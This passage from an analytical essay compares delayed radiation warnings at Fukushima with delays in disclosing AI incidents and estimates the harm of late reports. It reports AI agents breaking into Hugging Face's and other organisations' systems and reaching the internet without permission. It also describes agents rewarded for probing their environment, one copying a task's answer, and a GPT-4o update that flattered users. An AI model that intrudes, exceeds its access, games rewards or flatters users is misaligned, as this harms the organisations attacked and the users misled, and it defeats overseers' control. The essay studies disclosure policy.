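That is less than a year of natural background radiation for each person. The result also depends heavily on the guess about how many people the broadcast would have reached. If it had reached only 20% of the people in Tsushima, it would have helped 150 people. Roughly 20% of residents near the plant knew of the accident on its first evening.

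Iitate comes out worse, although its residents had weeks to act. Suppose that for every 1,000 residents, a clear warning in March had reached 900 and persuaded 450 to leave a month sooner, sparing each of them 4 mSv. They would still have received some radiation where they went. *External Doses Available for Epidemiological Studies* gives an average of 1.64 mSv over the first four months for residents of Nihonmatsu, so 1 mSv is a cautious figure for the extra month:

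450 × (4 − 1) = 1,350 mSv in total per 1,000 residents

The total for Tsushima is 900 mSv among 1,500 people, or 600 mSv per 1,000 people. On these assumptions, the slow failure in Iitate added more than twice as much to the average resident's dose as the missed broadcast in Tsushima did.

Radiation is only part of the harm a delay can add. More than 160,000 people left the areas around the plant, according to *Demographic transition and factors associated with remaining in place* (Morita, Nomura and colleagues, 2018). The 2,300 certified disaster-related deaths are equivalent to about 1.4% of that number, though the evacuation did not cause all of the deaths. The formula gives a negative number for a frail nursing-home resident who was in more danger from a hurried move than from the radiation, which means the delay helped that person.

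### What people could still decide on 23 March

The government released its first SPEEDI results on the evening of 23 March, when most people had already left Minamisoma. Morita and colleagues used questionnaires that 20,149 residents filled in at later radiation scans to estimate how many people were in the city each day. The population aged six or over fell to its lowest point on 22 March, the day before the release, when 7,107 people remained, or 11% of the number before the accident.

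By 21 March, the number of people in the part of the city under the order to stay indoors had fallen from 44,773 to 5,595. About 39,000 people had left, and departures sped up after the order on 15 March. A forecast that morning could have reached many of them while they were deciding when and which way to go.

The study relied on people's memories and missed those who never came back to be scanned. But its conclusion would change only if its estimate of the low point were wrong by several days. Namie and Katsurao had already moved their residents out of the area by the end of 15 March.

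Most of the airborne material had passed too. Ohba and colleagues list 13 plumes that reached land in March, ten on or before 22 March. Two more reached people who had stayed in Iwaki, a coastal city south of the plant, on 24 and 25 March, and another reached the Minamisoma area on 30 March. Iodine levels in these late plumes were generally low.

On 23 March, people living in Iitate could still have used the information, as could those who had left Minamisoma and were deciding whether to return. Both groups needed measurements of radiation on the ground more than a wind forecast.

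### A 13-hour intrusion and a 15-day deadline

OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, according to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. California's ordinary reporting deadline is about 28 times as long:

15 days × 24 hours ÷ 13 hours = 27.7

The 13 hours cover only part of the attack. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. The first recovered action dates from 9 July and the last from 13 July, a span of four and a half days, though most of the work happened in a single day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The deadline is more than three times as long as even the whole attack, so a report filed at the deadline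 would come too late to help the first victim.

The next table gives the share of harm still avoidable when a warning arrives, assuming that harm builds up at a constant rate and that the warning stops all further harm immediately.

| How long the harm takes | Warning after 1 day | After 3 days | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 hours (control of Hugging Face's servers) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.5 days (the time inside its systems) | 60% | 0% | 0% |
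| 38 days (Iitate, from the rain to the evacuation zone) | 97% | 92% | 61% |
| 6 months (a crisis in a user's chats) | 99% | 98% | 92% |

The real figure for Iitate after 15 days would be lower, because dose rates were highest at the start. The delays in the table also start on the day the harm begins, but most legal deadlines run from discovery, which in OpenAI's case came nine days later.

A report can still protect other companies. Suppose that agents have broken into one company and will use the same weakness to break into three more out of 1,000 within 15 days, at a cost of $1 million each. The average expected loss for the 1,000 companies is $3,000. If a prompt warning would reach 80% of them, half of those would fix the weakness, and each fix would cost $400 of staff time, a 15-day delay costs them:

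1,000 × 80% × 50% × ($3,000 − $400) = $1,040,000

None of that money helps the company that the agents broke into first.

The harm from a delay can be very different for a chat product. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot's safeguards fail in long conversations, and 10,000 teenagers in distress will talk to the chatbot every night for six months. A warning reaches the parents of 20% of them, and a quarter of those parents step in, so it affects 500 teenagers. If their parents didn't step in, bad replies would seriously harm 1 in 1,000 of these teenagers each month. Stepping in harms 1 in 5,000 each month by cutting some of them off from conversations that were helping them.

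500 × (0.1% − 0.02%) × 6 months = 2.4 teenagers spared serious harm

A warning that came 15 days late would spare 2.2 instead of 2.4, and one that came five months late would spare 0.4. These inputs are invented, and the true risk could be many times higher or lower, but changing it would not change the proportions. A developer has time to spend two weeks checking such a warning, but not to wait for a lawsuit to reveal the problem.

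This reasoning fails when harm comes all at once after months of warning signs, as it did in Tumbler Ridge. A report to the police two weeks after OpenAI banned the account would still have come more than seven months before the shooting, but a report the day after the shooting would have been too late to help the victims. Nobody knew in June 2025 how much time was left, which was a reason to act early.

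### The cases by the four questions

| Case | Who held the information | Who decided without it | What they could have done | Action window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minamisoma, 12 March 2011 | NISA | The city and newly arrived evacuees | Gone indoors and closed the windows | At least 2 hours |
| Tsushima, 15 March 2011 | The Off-site Centre and NISA | Namie's mayor and remaining families | Left by early afternoon; taken iodine tablets | At least 8 hours |
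| Haramachi, 15 March 2011 | NISA and other offices | Residents leaving through Iitate | Waited a day or kept driving | Hours before the plume; days for those who waited |
| Iitate, from 16 March 2011 | MEXT, NISA and the NSC | Residents and village officials | Moved away | Weeks |
| Cruise, October 2023 | More than 100 employees | California's DMV | Suspended or restricted the cars | As long as the cars ran with the defect |
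| OpenAI's agents, from May 2026 | One internal team, later on-call staff | Security managers, Hugging Face and other developers | Kept tests offline; cancelled exposed logins | 46 days from the first sighting; 19 hours once agents shared the logins |
| Claude's intrusions, from April 2026 | Anthropic, in records nobody had read closely | Three organisations | Replaced credentials and fixed weak points | Very short for the intrusions; months for securing systems afterwards |
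| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT users | Distrusted recent advice | Days |
| Safeguards in long chats | OpenAI | Parents, doctors and users | Limited sessions; asked about chats | Weeks or months |
| Tumbler Ridge, from June 2025 | About a dozen OpenAI employees and their leaders | Police and people close to the user | Visited, asked about guns, sought treatment | More than 7 months |

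Most of the AI cases allowed more time to act than the evacuation decisions did, but in several that time ended abruptly, as it did for OpenAI once its agents had found working logins. A deadline that suits a case with a long time to act is far too slow when only hours remain.

The people in the table also differ in how many others they could protect. The DMV could stop a whole fleet with one order, so informing it mattered more than informing any number of passengers. At Fukushima, a mayor could evacuate a town. Parents can usually protect only their own child, so a warning to parents has to reach many of them to do much good.

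### Hazards without a place on a map

A mayor who saw the fallout forecast for 15 March could tell whether the town was in its path. But an AI agent on the internet can attack any company whose login it finds, and a fault in a chatbot affects users wherever they live. More of the people who receive an AI warning will therefore turn out to have been safe, so a day's delay usually does less harm per person than it did in Tsushima.

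Over weeks, the same difference makes silence more harmful. Anyone with an instrument could measure the radiation around Fukushima. According to Asahi Shimbun, even Iitate's village office had its own reading. When Hiroshi Kanno phoned after the 14 March explosion, a former colleague told him that levels were "incredibly high" but rejected his suggestion to evacuate because the figure was not official.

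Outsiders have no similar way to check an AI developer's records. Even Hugging Face, which detected the break-in itself, could not tell whose agents were responsible.

### Users without another road

Evacuees had few routes to choose from, and only the Iitate road seemed usable from Minamisoma. Chatbot users can switch to a competitor, but they may know even less about its faults. Many would probably read a warning and carry on as before, so delaying it does less harm than it would if they had a safer product to switch to.

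Practice also helps. Tunstall and colleagues found that households that had been flooded before saved more, and some had a well-rehearsed routine for moving their belongings. Few parents have a routine for dealing with a chatbot that flatters their child, so a warning that told them what to do would change more decisions than one that only described the fault.

On the other hand, shortening a conversation or asking a teenager about one is much less dangerous than moving a hospital patient, so a warning to chatbot users can be worth giving even if few of them need it. Companies have even better options. Hugging Face could have cancelled an exposed login in minutes, at almost no risk to anyone. Delay therefore does more harm to a company with a clear repair to make than to an ordinary user without one, and companies can often do more with a few hours' notice than evacuees could.

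### Companies with an interest in silence

NISA belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, so it differed less from a self-interested company than it might seem. Still, officials mostly overlooked the SPEEDI maps, whereas Cruise's leaders stood to lose their permits. A commercial interest tends to make silence last longer, so more people make decisions without the information, though it doesn't make each day of silence more harmful.

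A commercial interest also affects what the company does before it reports an incident. Japanese officials could not retrieve a radioactive plume, but an AI developer can usually switch off its own system. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours, which ended most of the danger whether or not users knew about it. Cruise's leaders decided to keep their cars on the road. The worst case is a developer that stays silent and keeps the faulty system running, because outsiders then need the information most. In that case, a commercial interest makes delay more harmful than it was at Fukushima.

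A delay can still cause little harm. Cruise's silence probably delayed its suspension by about ten days, with roughly a 6% chance of another pedestrian injury in that time. That figure doesn't account for the risk from human drivers, who also hit pedestrians and would have driven some of Cruise's passengers if it had been suspended sooner.

### Warning signs of uncertain meaning

On 15 March 2011 people in Japan already knew that the reactors were in serious trouble, and they needed the SPEEDI forecast only to learn which way the radiation would spread. In May 2026 an OpenAI team saw agents on the internet but did not know whether this would ever hurt anyone. Most such signs probably never lead to harm, so the average delay in reporting one does less harm than the delay in releasing the SPEEDI maps.

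The example of the 1,000 companies shows how much this matters. Suppose that the sign has only a one in ten chance of leading to those three break-ins. The average expected loss falls from $3,000 to $300, but each company that acts still spends $400:

1,000 × 80% × 50% × ($300 − $400) = −$40,000

The warning now costs more than it saves. Sending it to all 1,000 companies would be worthwhile only if it had more than a 13% chance of being right ($400 ÷ $3,000).

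But OpenAI could have privately warned just the few developers running similar hacking tests. At least two of them, Anthropic and Meta, later found that their own models had attacked real systems. A private warning would have had little downside, and a much larger share of its recipients would have had incidents to find than if OpenAI had warned everyone. Although uncertainty is a good reason to delay a public alarm, it is a poor reason to delay warning those most likely to have the same problem.

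Uncertain warning signs also tend to come early, when there is the most time to check them. At Tumbler Ridge, human reviewers had already looked at the account, and some wanted to call the police. Their evidence was weaker than a map of the forecast radiation plume, but the people who could have used it had months to do so.

### Incidents that repeat

By 17 March, a radiation forecast for 15 March was almost useless to a family choosing an evacuation route. Information about an AI incident can stay useful for much longer, because other developers run similar systems and the same developer will run another test. If the developer withholds that information, new groups of people keep making decisions without it, and the harm grows. This is the clearest way in which delay by AI developers can be worse than the delay at Fukushima.

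OpenAI's first disclosure led Anthropic to find its own intrusions. Three days after that disclosure, Helen Toner, head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, called for "far more details" so that others could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published its technical report 33 days later.

Some of those details were useful to anyone who trains agents. Sabin describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some received rewards for doing so, which can reinforce the behaviour. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and was rewarded for completing the task.

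A developer that rewards its models in a similar way could have been teaching them the same habit without knowing it. It would not have needed to hear about this within 13 hours, but each training run before it found out could have strengthened the habit.

Nuclear engineers learned from Fukushima, and Japan rewrote its emergency rules. Large reactor accidents are usually decades apart, so engineers have years to study one before the next. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, reached the internet without permission in May and again in July, with an alert in between. When incidents are that close together, a report that comes out a month late may come after the next incident.
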